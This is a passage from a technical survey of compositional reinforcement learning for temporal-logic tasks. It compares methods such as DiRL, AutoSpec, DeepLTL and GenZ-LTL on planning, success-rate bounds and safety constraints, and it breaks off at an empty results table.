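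Bergeron and colleagues tested their method on four formulas in the video game with coloured shapes. Their agent satisfied all four and entered no unnecessary labelled regions. With skills from the original Boolean algebra instead, the agent entered one such region and failed on "eventually blue and never square". The minimum-violation skills took 32% longer to train on average. Planning for a new formula took less than 0.06 seconds, while training a reward-machine agent took between about 20 minutes and 8.5 hours. Four formulas are too few to estimate how often the learned skills depart from the graph.

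They also say that skill machines need fine-tuning to guarantee satisfaction. This is true if the storeroom can lock, but Theorem 3.4 is meant to guarantee this without fine-tuning when its assumptions hold.

### Safe-Comp

Chen and colleagues also take the agent's location into account, but their method, Safe-Comp, plans over individual environment states. It translates the formula into an automaton and builds a graph whose nodes pair an automaton state with an environment state. Each edge is weighted by the length of the route that the relevant skill would take. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the shortest path to an accepting automaton state.

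This corrects skill machines' tendency to choose the nearest coffee machine. In Safe-Comp's office tests, the two coffee machines have separate labels, so the planner can compare complete routes. It can also reject a storeroom with no route to the office. In a nine-room test, the agent had to visit either of two regions and then a third. The planner found a 37-step route, and the alternative would have taken at least 20 more steps.

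Safe-Comp keeps a direct and a safe skill for each goal and uses the direct one wherever it can. The algorithm follows the direct skill from each state and queries the environment about the next state. If the next state breaks the current constraint, or if the route returns to an earlier state, the algorithm substitutes the safe skill at that point. In one nine-room task, the combined policy took 28 steps, compared with 30 for the safe skill and 25 for the shortest safe route. Chen and colleagues note that switching only at the last moment can cause unnecessary detours.

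A late switch can also be unsafe. The direct skill might lead the agent through a one-way door into a corridor blocked by a decoration. Nothing forbidden happens until the last step, and by then the safe skill cannot get the agent out. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by saying that the combined policy is safe whenever the safe skill is safe and "free of dead ends or loops". This condition plays the same role as the reachability assumption for skill machines.

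The paper's abstract says the method ensures that "safety rules are never violated", but its list of contributions more accurately describes safety "with best effort". The paper assumes deterministic transitions, an environment that does not change after training, and an agent that trains in a simulator. The switching rule also needs an environment that can report the outcome of an action before the agent takes it.

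Even then, regions that touch each other can cause a failure. When the agent starts inside a group of connected regions, the safe skill learns to stay within the group but does not learn to avoid a particular part of it. If the office desk and a decoration are in adjoining labelled areas of the lobby, an agent that starts in the lobby may cross the decoration on its way to the desk. Chen and colleagues advise engineers to leave unlabelled space between the regions to reach and those to avoid.

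When transitions are random, a single query cannot reliably detect danger. If a step has a 10% chance of ending on a decoration, one simulated attempt misses the danger 90% of the time, and ten independent attempts all miss it 35% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest using expected route costs, safety margins around regions, or limits on the probability of a violation. Expected costs alone would not bound the risk, because a short route can have a low average cost and still break a decoration in one run out of ten.

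## Training one policy for each step and planning over their success rates

Comp-LTL and Safe-Comp both plan over a graph and assume that each skill will do exactly what the graph predicts. A planner can instead measure how often each skill succeeds and look for the sequence most likely to complete the task. This suits random transitions and imperfect skills because the success rates account for failures. However, a skill's success rate depends on where it starts, and therefore on which skills ran before it.

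### The SPECTRL language

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, introduced a small language called SPECTRL. Its predicates are conditions on a single state, such as "reach q" (the state is close to q) or "avoid O" (the state is outside region O), joined with "and" and "or". The language has no "not", so the user must supply "avoid O" as a condition in its own right. A specification φ takes one of four forms:

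- **achieve b**: some state in the run satisfies the predicate b.
- **φ₁ ensuring b**: the run satisfies φ₁, and every state in it satisfies b.
- **φ₁ ; φ₂**: the run splits into two parts, of which the earlier satisfies φ₁ and the later satisfies φ₂.
- **φ₁ or φ₂**: the run satisfies at least one of the two.

The running example becomes

(achieve c ; achieve o) ensuring avoid d.

An infinite run satisfies a SPECTRL specification if some finite prefix of it does. An "ensuring" constraint therefore applies only until the task is complete, as the avoidance clause in the running example does. SPECTRL cannot express an endless patrol or a permanent prohibition.

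The semicolon does not fix when the run splits, which can weaken an avoidance clause. Suppose an engineer writes "achieve c ; (achieve o ensuring avoid m)" to keep the agent out of the mail room once it has coffee. An agent that fetches coffee, walks through the mail room and then goes to the office satisfies this specification, because the split can come after the mail room. The same run violates the LTL formula F(c ∧ X(¬m U o)).

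### From a specification to an abstract graph

DiRL, a method from Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, begins by turning a SPECTRL specification into an abstract graph. Each vertex stands for a region of the state space, and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one region to the next. The construction follows the four forms:

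- "Achieve b" gives one edge, from the start vertex to the region where b holds.
- "Ensuring b" adds b to the safety condition of every edge and removes the states that violate b from every target region.
- The semicolon draws edges from the final vertices of the first graph to the vertices that directly follow the start of the second.
- "Or" merges the two start vertices.

For the running example, the graph is a line with three vertices, start, coffee and office, and both edges carry the condition "avoid d". The edges are the same two reach-avoid tasks as the stages of the task automaton. Such a graph never has a cycle, and it has at most one more vertex than the specification has operators. A run satisfies the specification exactly when it follows a path through the graph to a final vertex and stays safe on every edge of that path.

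The graph comes from the specification alone, so it contains no information about walls, doors or slippery floors. DiRL learns about these by training a policy, called an edge policy, for each edge and measuring how often it succeeds.

### DiRL step by step

If an edge policy succeeds with probability P, DiRL gives its edge a weight of −log P, which is zero when success is certain and grows as success becomes less likely. Because the logarithm turns products into sums, the path with the lowest total weight is the one with the largest product of success rates. Dijkstra's algorithm finds such a path by processing vertices in order of their distance from the start.

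DiRL trains the policies while this search is running. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick the unprocessed vertex with the cheapest known path from the start.
2. If it is a final vertex, stop and return the policies along that path.
3. Otherwise, run those policies many times and record the states in which they reach the vertex. These states are a sample from the induced distribution.
4. Train a policy for each outgoing edge, starting from the recorded states, and estimate its success rate.

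Suppose the office has two coffee machines, A and B, and the specification names them separately: ((achieve A or achieve B) ; achieve o) ensuring avoid d. DiRL first trains policies for reaching each machine:

| Path | Success rates along the path | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start → A | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| Start → B | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Start → A → office | 0.98 × 0.60 ≈ 0.59 | 0.531 |
| Start → B → office | 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92 | 0.082 |

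Machine A can be reached more reliably than machine B, so DiRL processes A next and trains a policy from A to the office. That policy succeeds only 60% of the time because a door near A often sticks. B is now the unprocessed vertex that can be reached most reliably, so DiRL trains a policy from B to the office too. DiRL then processes the office, whose most reliable path runs through B, and the search ends.

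This order of work can avoid unnecessary training. If the policy from A had succeeded 98% of the time, the path through A would have had a cost of 0.040, which is less than the cost of reaching B. DiRL would then have stopped without training a policy from B to the office.

The choice depends on the specification having a separate vertex for each machine. If the specification is only "achieve c", both machines belong to one region, and the coffee policy goes to A because it can reach A more reliably. DiRL then trains the office policy from A, but training cannot stop the door from sticking. The options in HRM had the same weakness.

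Discounting does not affect the search, because the search uses undiscounted success probabilities. It can still affect the edge policies, which Jothimurugan and colleagues trained with discounted, shaped rewards in their robot-arm experiments. The shaped reward adds a term for closeness to the target and a penalty for leaving the safe region, so a policy may gain more reward by cutting across a decoration than it loses to the penalty. Such a run counts as a failure, which lowers the edge's measured success rate, and the search can then choose another path if there is one.

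### Why the product is a lower bound

Let a path have edges e₁ to e_k, and let η_j be the distribution of states from which the policy for e_j starts when the agent follows the path. The probability that every edge succeeds in turn is

P(e₁ from η₁) × P(e₂ from η₂) × … × P(e_k from η_k) = exp(−cost).

The formula relies on the Markov property. Each factor is the probability that an edge succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, so failures on different edges need not be independent.

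The satisfaction probability is at least this product, and it can be higher for two reasons. The agent may fail on the planned path but satisfy the specification by another, for example by passing machine B on its way to A. The product also counts a run only if each stage succeeds from the moment the agent first completes the previous one. If the safety conditions differ between stages, a run that fails this test may still satisfy the specification when the previous stage is treated as ending later. Neither reason applies to the running example, which has one path and one safety condition, so its satisfaction probability equals the product.

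The theorem concerns the true success probabilities, but DiRL only estimates them from test runs, so a guarantee also requires confidence intervals. The bound holds for only one start distribution.

### How quickly the product shrinks

For a ten-step task, the product rule gives:

| Success rate of each step | Success rate of ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 |

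For a ten-step plan to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed with probability 0.99^(1/10) ≈ 0.999, which allows about one failure in a thousand attempts.

Each step's success rate has to be measured from the states where the previous step ends. Suppose the office skill always succeeds if it starts on the corridor side of the coffee machine, but only half the time if it starts on the wall side. In training, 90% of its episodes began on the corridor side, so its success rate was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The coffee skill ends on the wall side 80% of the time, so the office skill's success rate after it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. If the other nine steps of a ten-step task each succeed 99% of the time, the overall success rate calculated from the training rate is 0.87, but the true rate is 0.55.

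DiRL prevents this error by training and testing the office skill on the states that the coffee skill produces. To do so, it must be able to restart a simulation from any state it has already seen. Otherwise, the agent has to repeat the whole path every time it needs a new starting state.

### The mismatch in recent robot experiments

In 2026, several groups measured how much worse skills perform when they follow one another. Their robots did not use temporal-logic specifications, but the product rule applies in the same way.

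In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) studied vision-language-action skills, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They tested 64 ordered pairs of skills in simulation, ten times each. The mean success rate was 98.0% for skills in isolation but 14.2% when one skill directly followed another. Returning the arm to its starting pose between skills raised the latter rate to 82.8%.

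Most of the remaining failures came from objects that the previous skill had moved. For example, the arm drove into an open drawer on its way to push a plate. Hiding the moved objects from the camera made no significant difference, but putting them back raised the success rate to 92.8%. Zhang and colleagues then recorded the space that each skill sweeps through during its successful runs. Before starting a skill, their system checks that space for obstacles and runs a short program to clear any it finds. This brought the success rate to 92.3%.

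The loss is much smaller when each skill trains on its predecessor's end states. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm in this way to reach a cube, grasp it and lift it:

| | Reach | Grasp | Lift | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested separately | 0.978 | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.907 |
| Tested in the chain | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.985 | 0.858 |

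No skill's success rate fell by more than three percentage points, but the product of these rates fell by five. A single policy for the whole task had a higher average success rate than the chain of skills, at 0.914, although one of its 15 training runs failed completely. The single policy needed about 292,000 training steps, compared with about 195,000 for the chain.

The loss is larger on longer tasks. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested skills on household tasks with up to 26 steps. From clean starting states, the grasping skill succeeded in 28 of 29 attempts and the door-opening skill in all 7. When the same skills ran in sequence, the robot completed on average only 19.5% of a task's planned steps. The samples are small, and one person scored progress by watching videos, but the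 gap is too large for these limitations to explain all of it.

An engineer can also leave the skills unchanged and add an explicit bridging motion between them, as *SkillWeave* (2026) does. Earlier methods required further reinforcement learning to learn a transition policy, fine-tune the skills or train them to end in more suitable states.

### Why the search can miss the best path

Dijkstra's algorithm finds an optimal path when each edge has a fixed, non-negative weight. If two paths lead to the same vertex, any continuation adds the same weight to both, so the algorithm can discard the path with the higher total weight. In DiRL, an edge's weight depends on the states in which the agent reaches the start of that edge, and those states depend on the path it took.

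Suppose the task is to fetch coffee or tea, then mail, then go to the office. The coffee route enters the mail room by a side door, where the agent often gets stuck behind a table, and the tea route enters by the main door:

| Route | Reaches the mail | Mail to office from there | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through coffee | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Through tea | 0.90 | 0.97 | **0.87** |

DiRL processes the mail vertex once, using the path through coffee because it has the higher success rate. It trains the office policy only on the states this path leads to and returns a plan that succeeds 57% of the time. The lower bound is still correct for this plan, but a better plan exists. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their search order "an effective heuristic".

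Keeping a separate vertex for every way of arriving would solve the problem, but the number of vertices would grow exponentially. A task with ten two-way choices in a row has 1,024 paths. The researchers also point out that DiRL always follows one fixed path, while the best policy might choose its next subgoal based on where in a region it arrives.

A planner can restore fixed costs by using a lower bound on each skill's success rate that holds from every state where the skill may begin. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) proves that if each skill succeeds with at least the probability in the planner's model, the whole task succeeds at least as often as the model predicts. In the coffee-machine example, the office skill's bound would be 0.50, its success rate from the wall side. The skill achieves 0.60 after this particular coffee skill, but the 0.50 bound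 is valid whichever skill came before. Test runs alone cannot establish such a bound for every state of a continuous environment, which is what certified edge policies are meant to do.

### Experiments with DiRL in 2021

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in two buildings, with 9 and 16 rooms, in which the agent chooses its speed and direction. In the task that motivated the method, the agent has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then the top-right room, without touching an obstacle. The bottom-right room looks easier to reach because the obstacle is on the way to the top-left room, but walls block the direct route from the bottom-right room to the top-right one. A learner that optimises only the first step will therefore wrongly choose the bottom-right room.

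They compared DiRL with five methods:

- the original SPECTRL tool, which trains one policy with a shaped reward
- Q-learning with a reward machine
- HRM
- TLTL, which rewards a policy for how nearly a run satisfies a temporal-logic formula
- R-AVI, which also plans over regions but retrains its edge policies many times.

Most of these methods did reasonably well when the agent had to reach only one room in the 9-room building. They failed on the tasks that combined a choice of corner with a further goal, except that R-AVI learned the version without obstacles. Tasks in the 16-room building had up to four such choices in sequence. DiRL learned good policies for all of these tasks, while none of the other methods got beyond one choice. The number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph, because each edge policy takes about the same amount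 of training.

In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to approach a block, grip it, lift it and move it to a target. DiRL again learned effective policies and the other methods did not. The room and robot-arm results provide little evidence about avoidance when transitions are random, because movement in the rooms was deterministic and the robot-arm specifications contained no avoidance clause.

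### Skills that work in any order

DiRL adapts each skill to the one before it, for one particular path. A different task may use the same skills in another order, and then the induced distributions change. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, instead trained skills for the worst possible order. They treat training as a game in which an adversary chooses the next subtask each time the agent completes one. When a skill ends in state s, its value is

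the minimum over possible next subtasks σ of V(s, σ),

where V(s, σ) is the value of starting subtask σ in state s. The skill therefore learns to end in states from which every next subtask is feasible.

Suppose the agent can stop on either side of the coffee machine, and the next subtask may be the office or the mail room. To keep the example simple, let the values be success probabilities:

| Where the coffee skill ends | Office next | Mail next | Worst case |
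|---|---|---|---|
| North side | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| South side | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** |

Robust training sends the agent to the south side, which lowers the success rate on a task with only coffee and the office from 99% to 90%.

In finite problems, a version of Q-learning converges to the best strategy for this game. The researchers also developed two neural-network versions, ROSAC and AROSAC, which lack this guarantee. AROSAC trains all the skills in parallel but performed somewhat worse. Both maximise discounted reward, so their values are not the probability of satisfying the specification. It also means that a skill avoids hazards only to the extent that its reward penalises them.

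In the 2023 experiments, a robot had to pass through up to five rooms using a given sequence of exits, and a simulated racing car had to complete up to 25 track segments. ROSAC and AROSAC beat all four comparison methods, both when the order of subtasks was random and when it came from a search for the hardest order.

One of the methods that performed worse, based on dataset aggregation, also trained every skill on the states that other skills had produced. It still failed on long sequences because the skills kept ending in states that made the next skill difficult. In the rooms, for example, the robot sometimes left through the left half of an exit, which made it hard to reach the right-hand exit of the next room. Training a skill from its predecessor's end states is therefore not always enough, and the predecessor may have to learn to end in different states.

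### Refining a specification that is hard to learn

The abstract graph itself can cause failures, for instance when a region includes a trap. In December 2025, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, presented AutoSpec, which looks for edges whose success rate is below a threshold and changes the graph around them. It aims to produce a refinement, meaning a specification such that every run that satisfies it also satisfies the original. AutoSpec tries four kinds of change in turn:

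| Change | What it does | Does the new specification imply the original? |
|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine | Shrinks the target region to the part the agent has reached, and the safe region to exclude places where runs failed | Yes |
| AddRefine | Adds a waypoint halfway along an edge and keeps the safety condition on both halves | Yes |
| PastRefine | Shrinks the region where an edge begins to the states from which it succeeded | Yes, but success rates may no longer be comparable |
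| OrRefine | Adds a route through another vertex that already leads to the target | Not always |

Ambadkar and colleagues state a theorem that all four changes give a refinement. This holds for SeqRefine because a run that reaches a smaller target through a smaller safe region also reaches the larger target through the larger region. For AddRefine, a run that is safe on both halves of an edge is safe on the whole edge.

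The proof for OrRefine has a gap. When the edge from u to u′ is too hard, OrRefine adds an edge from u to another vertex v that has its own edge to u′. The proof shows that going from u through v to u′ satisfies the original specification. But v may have edges to other vertices, and the proof does not cover runs that take them.

Suppose the specification is to fetch coffee or mail without touching a decoration, and then to go either to the office by any route or to the laboratory without touching a decoration. If the step from coffee to the office is too hard, OrRefine adds an edge from coffee to mail. This edge inherits the safety condition for going to the office, which allows touching decorations. The new graph accepts an agent that fetches coffee, touches a decoration, fetches the mail and then goes to the laboratory without touching another. The original specification rejects this run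 because the agent touched a decoration between fetching coffee and reaching the laboratory. AutoSpec could prevent this by directing the new edge to a copy of the mail vertex whose only outgoing edge leads to the office.

PastRefine is sound for individual runs but can make success rates misleading if it shrinks the start region of the whole task. Suppose an agent always fails in the half of runs that begin in a locked room and succeeds in 90% of the others. Its satisfaction probability is 45%. If AutoSpec removes the locked room from the start region and tests only from the remaining states, it will measure 90%, although the agent behaves as before.

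In a building with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from almost zero to about 60%. With randomly placed walls and regions, the rate rose from about 20% to between 50% and 60%. The researchers calculated these figures by multiplying the success rates of the edges along the best path, rather than by counting successful runs of the whole task. The product is correct only if they tested each edge from the states where the previous edge ended.

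AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. With a different base algorithm, which spread its training across all the edges at once, several edges never succeeded and AutoSpec could not refine them. In the example of the storeroom whose door locks behind the agent, suppose the coffee skill sometimes goes to the kitchen. Only those runs can lead to the office, so PastRefine can use them to remove the storeroom from the coffee region. If the skill always goes to the storeroom, every attempt to reach the office fails, and the runs provide no evidence that the kitchen would be any better.

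## Single policies that follow formulas they were not trained on

DiRL trains a separate policy π(a | s) for each edge of its graph. A single neural network π(a | s, z) can replace these policies if its extra input z describes what to do now and perhaps what to do afterwards. The agent attempts a different random task in each training episode. A new formula only produces new values of z, so the agent can attempt it zero-shot.

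Such a network can apply what it learned on one task to similar ones, but it is not guaranteed to behave correctly for a z it has never seen. How well it generalizes therefore depends heavily on what z contains.

### A rule for reusing learned transitions

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) keeps separate policies but gives an explicit rule for when an agent may reuse one in a new task. The agent first learns a set of training formulas with LPOPL, which produces one policy for each formula that remains as a task progresses. The method then runs each policy many times from every environment state and counts which automaton transitions it causes. This turns the policies into options with two conditions: e₁, which must stay true while the option runs, and e₂, which becomes true when it succeeds. The counts also give the probability of reaching e₂ from each state.

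For a new formula, the algorithm checks every transition of the formula's automaton. An option qualifies for a transition only if it can cause that transition and keeps the automaton in its current state until then. The algorithm deletes every transition that has no qualifying option and searches the rest for a path to acceptance. At each stage, the agent runs the option with the highest estimated probability of success. If the option fails to advance the automaton, the agent discards it and tries the next. If no options are left, the agent reports failure.

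In the office, an option learned for F o has the condition e₁ = ¬o, which allows the agent to step on decorations. The option does not qualify for ¬d U (o ∧ ¬d), because the automaton for that formula stays in its current state only while both o and d are false. An agent that has learned only F c and F o will therefore not attempt the running example. This rule can match single transitions of otherwise different tasks, whereas LPOPL shares a policy only when two tasks have the same formula left to satisfy.

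In the 2022 experiments, the agent trained on 50 formulas in a grid based on Minecraft, then completed more than 90% of 500 new tasks without breaking any safety constraint. The researchers also used the method on a four-legged robot with an arm, which fetched and delivered household objects.

Liu and colleagues call the algorithm sound, meaning that if it reports success, the run satisfied the formula. This applies to finished runs and does not guarantee that a run will satisfy the formula. If the floor is slippery, the agent may still slide onto a decoration while running an option that tries to avoid them. It will run that option if no other has a better chance of success.

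### Giving the network the remaining formula

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a single network whose input z encodes the formula that remains after progression. It represents the formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and propositions at the leaves. A graph neural network passes information from the leaves up to the root, and the vector at the root is z. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the formula progresses to "true" and −1 when it progresses to "false".

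The best policy that uses only the current state and the remaining formula provably achieves the same expected discounted return as the best policy that uses the whole history of the run, so the agent needs no memory of its own. But this result applies to optimal policies, not trained networks, and because the return is discounted, an optimal policy may still take a quick, risky route.

The network also has to learn what the operators mean. To make this easier, Vaezipoor and colleagues first train it in an environment with only one state, where each action makes one proposition true. There the agent learns to satisfy formulas in as few steps as possible before it has to learn to move.

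The 2021 experiments tested LTL2Action in LetterWorld, a 7 by 7 grid in which each of 12 letters appears twice. The agent had to reach some letters and avoid others, with tasks drawn from more than 970 million possibilities. Its average reward, the success rate minus the violation rate, was 0.98, compared with 0.32 for a network that received the original formula without progression. LTL2Action still scored 0.98 on formulas up to twice as deep as those in training. On formulas with three parallel parts, rather than the training maximum of two, its score fell to 0.57, or 0.64 with the extra training on formulas.

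*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) explains that LTL2Action works only for co-safe formulas, because other formulas may never progress to "true". In the running example, G ¬d remains after the delivery, so the agent would never receive a positive reward. An engineer has to write the task in its "until" form instead.

### Giving the network a path through the automaton

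An automaton already encodes what the temporal operators require, so later methods derive z from it. GCRL-LTL (Qiu, Mao and Zhu, 2023) trains a policy to pursue any single proposition and uses a weighted graph search to choose the next one. RAD-embeddings (Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2024) represents a whole finite automaton as a vector.

In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) criticise GCRL-LTL for considering safety when it carries out a plan but not when it chooses one. In their example, a robot may go to either a green or a yellow zone but must never touch blue. If a blue zone is in the way of the green one, the robot should choose yellow from the start.

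DeepLTL searches the automaton for every path to acceptance. For an endless task, such a path ends in a cycle through an accepting state. Each step of a path becomes a reach-avoid pair, made up of a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid. In training, the agent receives random sequences of these pairs, starting with short, easy ones. It gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for producing a label it should avoid. Given a new formula, the agent estimates the value of each path from its current state and follows the one with the highest value until the automaton changes state, then chooses again.

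Some endless tasks, such as F G a, also require the agent to eventually enter a and never leave. The automaton represents the commitment to stay as a jump between two of its states, and DeepLTL adds this jump to the agent's actions.

In the 2024 experiments, DeepLTL succeeded in at least 86% of episodes on each of 16 finite tasks. LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL each had a success rate below 10% on at least one task.

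StructLTL, a 2026 method by Jackermeier and colleagues, replaces the sets of labels with short Boolean formulas. For example, if the propositions are a, b, c and d, and the labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} all cause the desired transition, the formula a ∧ ¬c describes exactly this set. An attention mechanism then adjusts the representation of the current step using a weighted average over the whole sequence, with less weight on distant steps.

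The formulas help the network handle new combinations of propositions. In a simulated warehouse, agents trained on conjunctions of at most two propositions were tested on conjunctions of three, such as carrying a crate and a vase in region A. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of episodes, depending on the task, and DeepLTL in 4% to 78%.

GenZ-LTL, by Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, gives the network only the current step. For the running example, the inputs at "coffee needed" are:

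| Method | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the tree of the whole remaining formula |
| RAD-embeddings | a vector for the remaining automaton |
| GCRL-LTL | the goal c |
| DeepLTL | label sets for "reach c, avoid d", then "reach o, avoid d" |
| StructLTL | the formulas (c ∧ ¬d, d), then (o ∧ ¬d, d) |
| GenZ-LTL | "reach c, avoid d" |

### How much safety DeepLTL trades for speed

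Jackermeier and Abate describe a reward scheme that would remove most of the preference for quick, risky routes. Called eventual discounting, it discounts only visits to accepting states and not the steps between them. Under this scheme, the optimal policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the best possible by at most

2 log(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest expected number of visits to accepting states, over all policies, in runs that fail. In the running example, a run that enters "accepted" has already succeeded, so O is zero. The optimal policy is then also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

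They nevertheless discount every step, because they want efficient policies even if the satisfaction probability is slightly lower. The drop in probability can be larger than that. With γ = 0.94, the setting Vaezipoor and colleagues used in LetterWorld, a route that is sure to succeed but takes ten extra steps keeps only 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54 of its value. Suppose a shorter route succeeds with probability p and otherwise violates a constraint on its last step. Its value relative to a sure route of the same length is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The shorter route and the sure, longer one are equally good when p is about 0.77, so an optimal agent would accept a violation risk of up to 23% to save ten steps. With γ = 0.998 and a detour of 100 steps, it would accept a risk of about 9%.

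The agent uses the same discounted values to choose among paths through the automaton, so this preference affects the plan as well as the movements.

### GenZ-LTL step by step

GenZ-LTL also begins by searching the Büchi automaton for paths that lead to an accepting cycle. Each label that moves the automaton from its current state along one of these paths is a possible subgoal α⁺. Every label that leads off all of the paths goes into the avoid set A⁻. In the running example, the subgoal at "coffee needed" is {c}, and A⁻ contains the labels that include d.

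Guo and colleagues simplify what the network observes. In ZoneEnv, a version of Safety Gym with coloured zones, the robot has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. GenZ-LTL replaces these with two sets, one for the zones to reach and one for the nearest zones to avoid. The network's input no longer identifies colours, so it can handle new ones. When the number of colours increased from four to ten, the success rate on tasks with three subgoals fell only from 96% to 93%. This simplification requires every proposition to have the same type of sensor reading.

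The agent trains on one random subgoal at a time. When it succeeds, it receives another and continues from its current state. It therefore practises each subgoal from states where other subgoals end, which reduces the mismatch that affects separately trained skills.

Safety has its own value function. Let h(s) be 1 if the label of s is in A⁻ and −1 otherwise. The reachability value is

V_h(s) = the maximum of h over all states in the run that starts at s.

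A single violation makes this maximum 1, however many safe steps surround it. The feasible set S_f contains the states from which some policy can keep V_h at or below zero. If V_r is the expected discounted reward for reaching subgoals, the objective is:

- from states in S_f, maximise V_r subject to V_h ≤ 0
- from all other states, where a violation is unavoidable, minimise V_h.

Because S_f is unknown, the agent cannot solve this problem directly. GenZ-LTL instead trains a second network that produces a multiplier λ(s) ≥ 0 for each state. It trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ(s) times a measure of violation, while λ(s) grows wherever violations continue. Unlike the fixed penalties in the Logical Options Framework, these multipliers can increase until the policy changes.

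At run time, the agent chooses the subgoal with the largest V_r − λV_h. If it has not reached the subgoal within a time limit, it switches to the best remaining one. The limit is somewhat longer than the longest time any subgoal took at the end of training. Guo and colleagues tested this with the formula

¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta)

in a layout where blue and green did not overlap. The agent usually tried for blue and green first, because those zones were closer, and went to magenta when time ran out. Agents trained with the other methods got stuck.

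### The constraint is trained for, not enforced

GenZ-LTL's avoid-set constraint affects only what the policy learns. Nothing blocks a forbidden action at run time, although Guo and colleagues call the avoid set a hard constraint. Their argument that switching subgoals is sound depends on the agent having respected the avoid set during the failed attempt, which training does not guarantee.

Random outcomes weaken the constraint further. V_h describes the worst moment of one run, but runs from the same state can differ. GenZ-LTL fits V_h by least squares, so the network learns the average over runs. If a run from s has a violation with probability p, this average is

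p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which is zero or less whenever p is at most one half. Even if training met the constraint exactly, a policy could therefore break a decoration in half of its runs. The measured rates are far lower, probably because a violation also ends the episode and prevents the agent from earning further rewards.

### How the methods compare

Guo and colleagues tested all five methods that existed in 2025, with five training runs per method and 100 test episodes per training run. These are the averages for the four harder formulas in each environment:

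| Method | LetterWorld success | LetterWorld violations | ZoneEnv success | ZoneEnv violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| DeepLTL | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| GenZ-LTL | **0.95** | **0.00** | **0.98** | 0.01 |

Most failures were unfinished tasks rather than violations. RAD-embeddings, for example, almost never violated the harder ZoneEnv formulas but did not finish the task in about 30% of runs.

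The averages also understate the difference in safety. Three of the four ZoneEnv formulas begin with F, so an agent that breaks an ordering rule can start the sequence again. In the fourth, a violation is final, and DeepLTL had a violation rate of 12%, compared with 1% for GenZ-LTL.

DeepLTL's results in LetterWorld depend on how the agent chooses its actions. In the original tests, the agent sampled actions from the policy's distribution and succeeded in at least 97% of episodes on every finite LetterWorld task. Guo and colleagues had the agent choose actions deterministically and measured success rates of 81% to 91% on four of the original formulas. They found that sampling raised DeepLTL's success rate but also its violation rate.

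The endless tasks required agents to keep visiting certain zones, or stay in one, without ever entering others. On three such tasks in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL's violation rates were 0.03 to 0.07, compared with 0.13 to 0.39 for DeepLTL and 0.14 to 0.40 for GCRL-LTL. In LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL had no violations, and DeepLTL's rates were 0.04 to 0.09.

These episodes were ten times as long as those in training (10,000 steps in ZoneEnv), but a clause such as G ¬d has no time limit. If the risk per step stayed constant, a violation rate of 7% over 10,000 steps would become 52% over 100,000.

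GenZ-LTL had its largest advantage with a simulated four-legged robot, whose joints are harder to control. On the harder formulas, it succeeded 93% of the time, while DeepLTL never succeeded. The networks were the same size as those for the simpler robot, and the episode also ended if the robot fell on its head, so the results depend as much on how well each method learned to walk as on how well it followed formulas.

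### The dispute over looking ahead

Guo and colleagues argue that an agent should consider only its current subgoal. Training can cover only a few of the possible sequences of subgoals, and a network may behave badly on formulas longer than those it was trained on. In their tests with up to 12 subgoals, DeepLTL's success rate fell quickly as formulas grew, while GenZ-LTL's remained high. Looking ahead is also less useful if the agent cannot see where its later goals are. When the researchers hid half of the environment, GenZ-LTL again did better than DeepLTL.

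The best way to reach one subgoal may make the next one impossible. Vaezipoor and colleagues showed this in 2021 using rooms that lock on entry. An agent that considered only its next goal succeeded in half of the tasks.

Jackermeier and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL in their version of ZoneEnv, where the green zones vanish when the robot first enters a purple one. Suppose the task is to visit both colours. The nearest purple zone is 100 steps away and the nearest green zone is 150 steps away. With γ = 0.998, the purple subgoal is worth 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82 and the green one 0.998¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.74, so an agent that compares single subgoals goes to purple first and can never finish. An agent that compares whole sequences would go to green first, because "purple, then green" is worth nothing and "green, then purple" is worth about 0.61 if the second leg takes another 100 steps.

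The success rates on four tasks of this kind were:

| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
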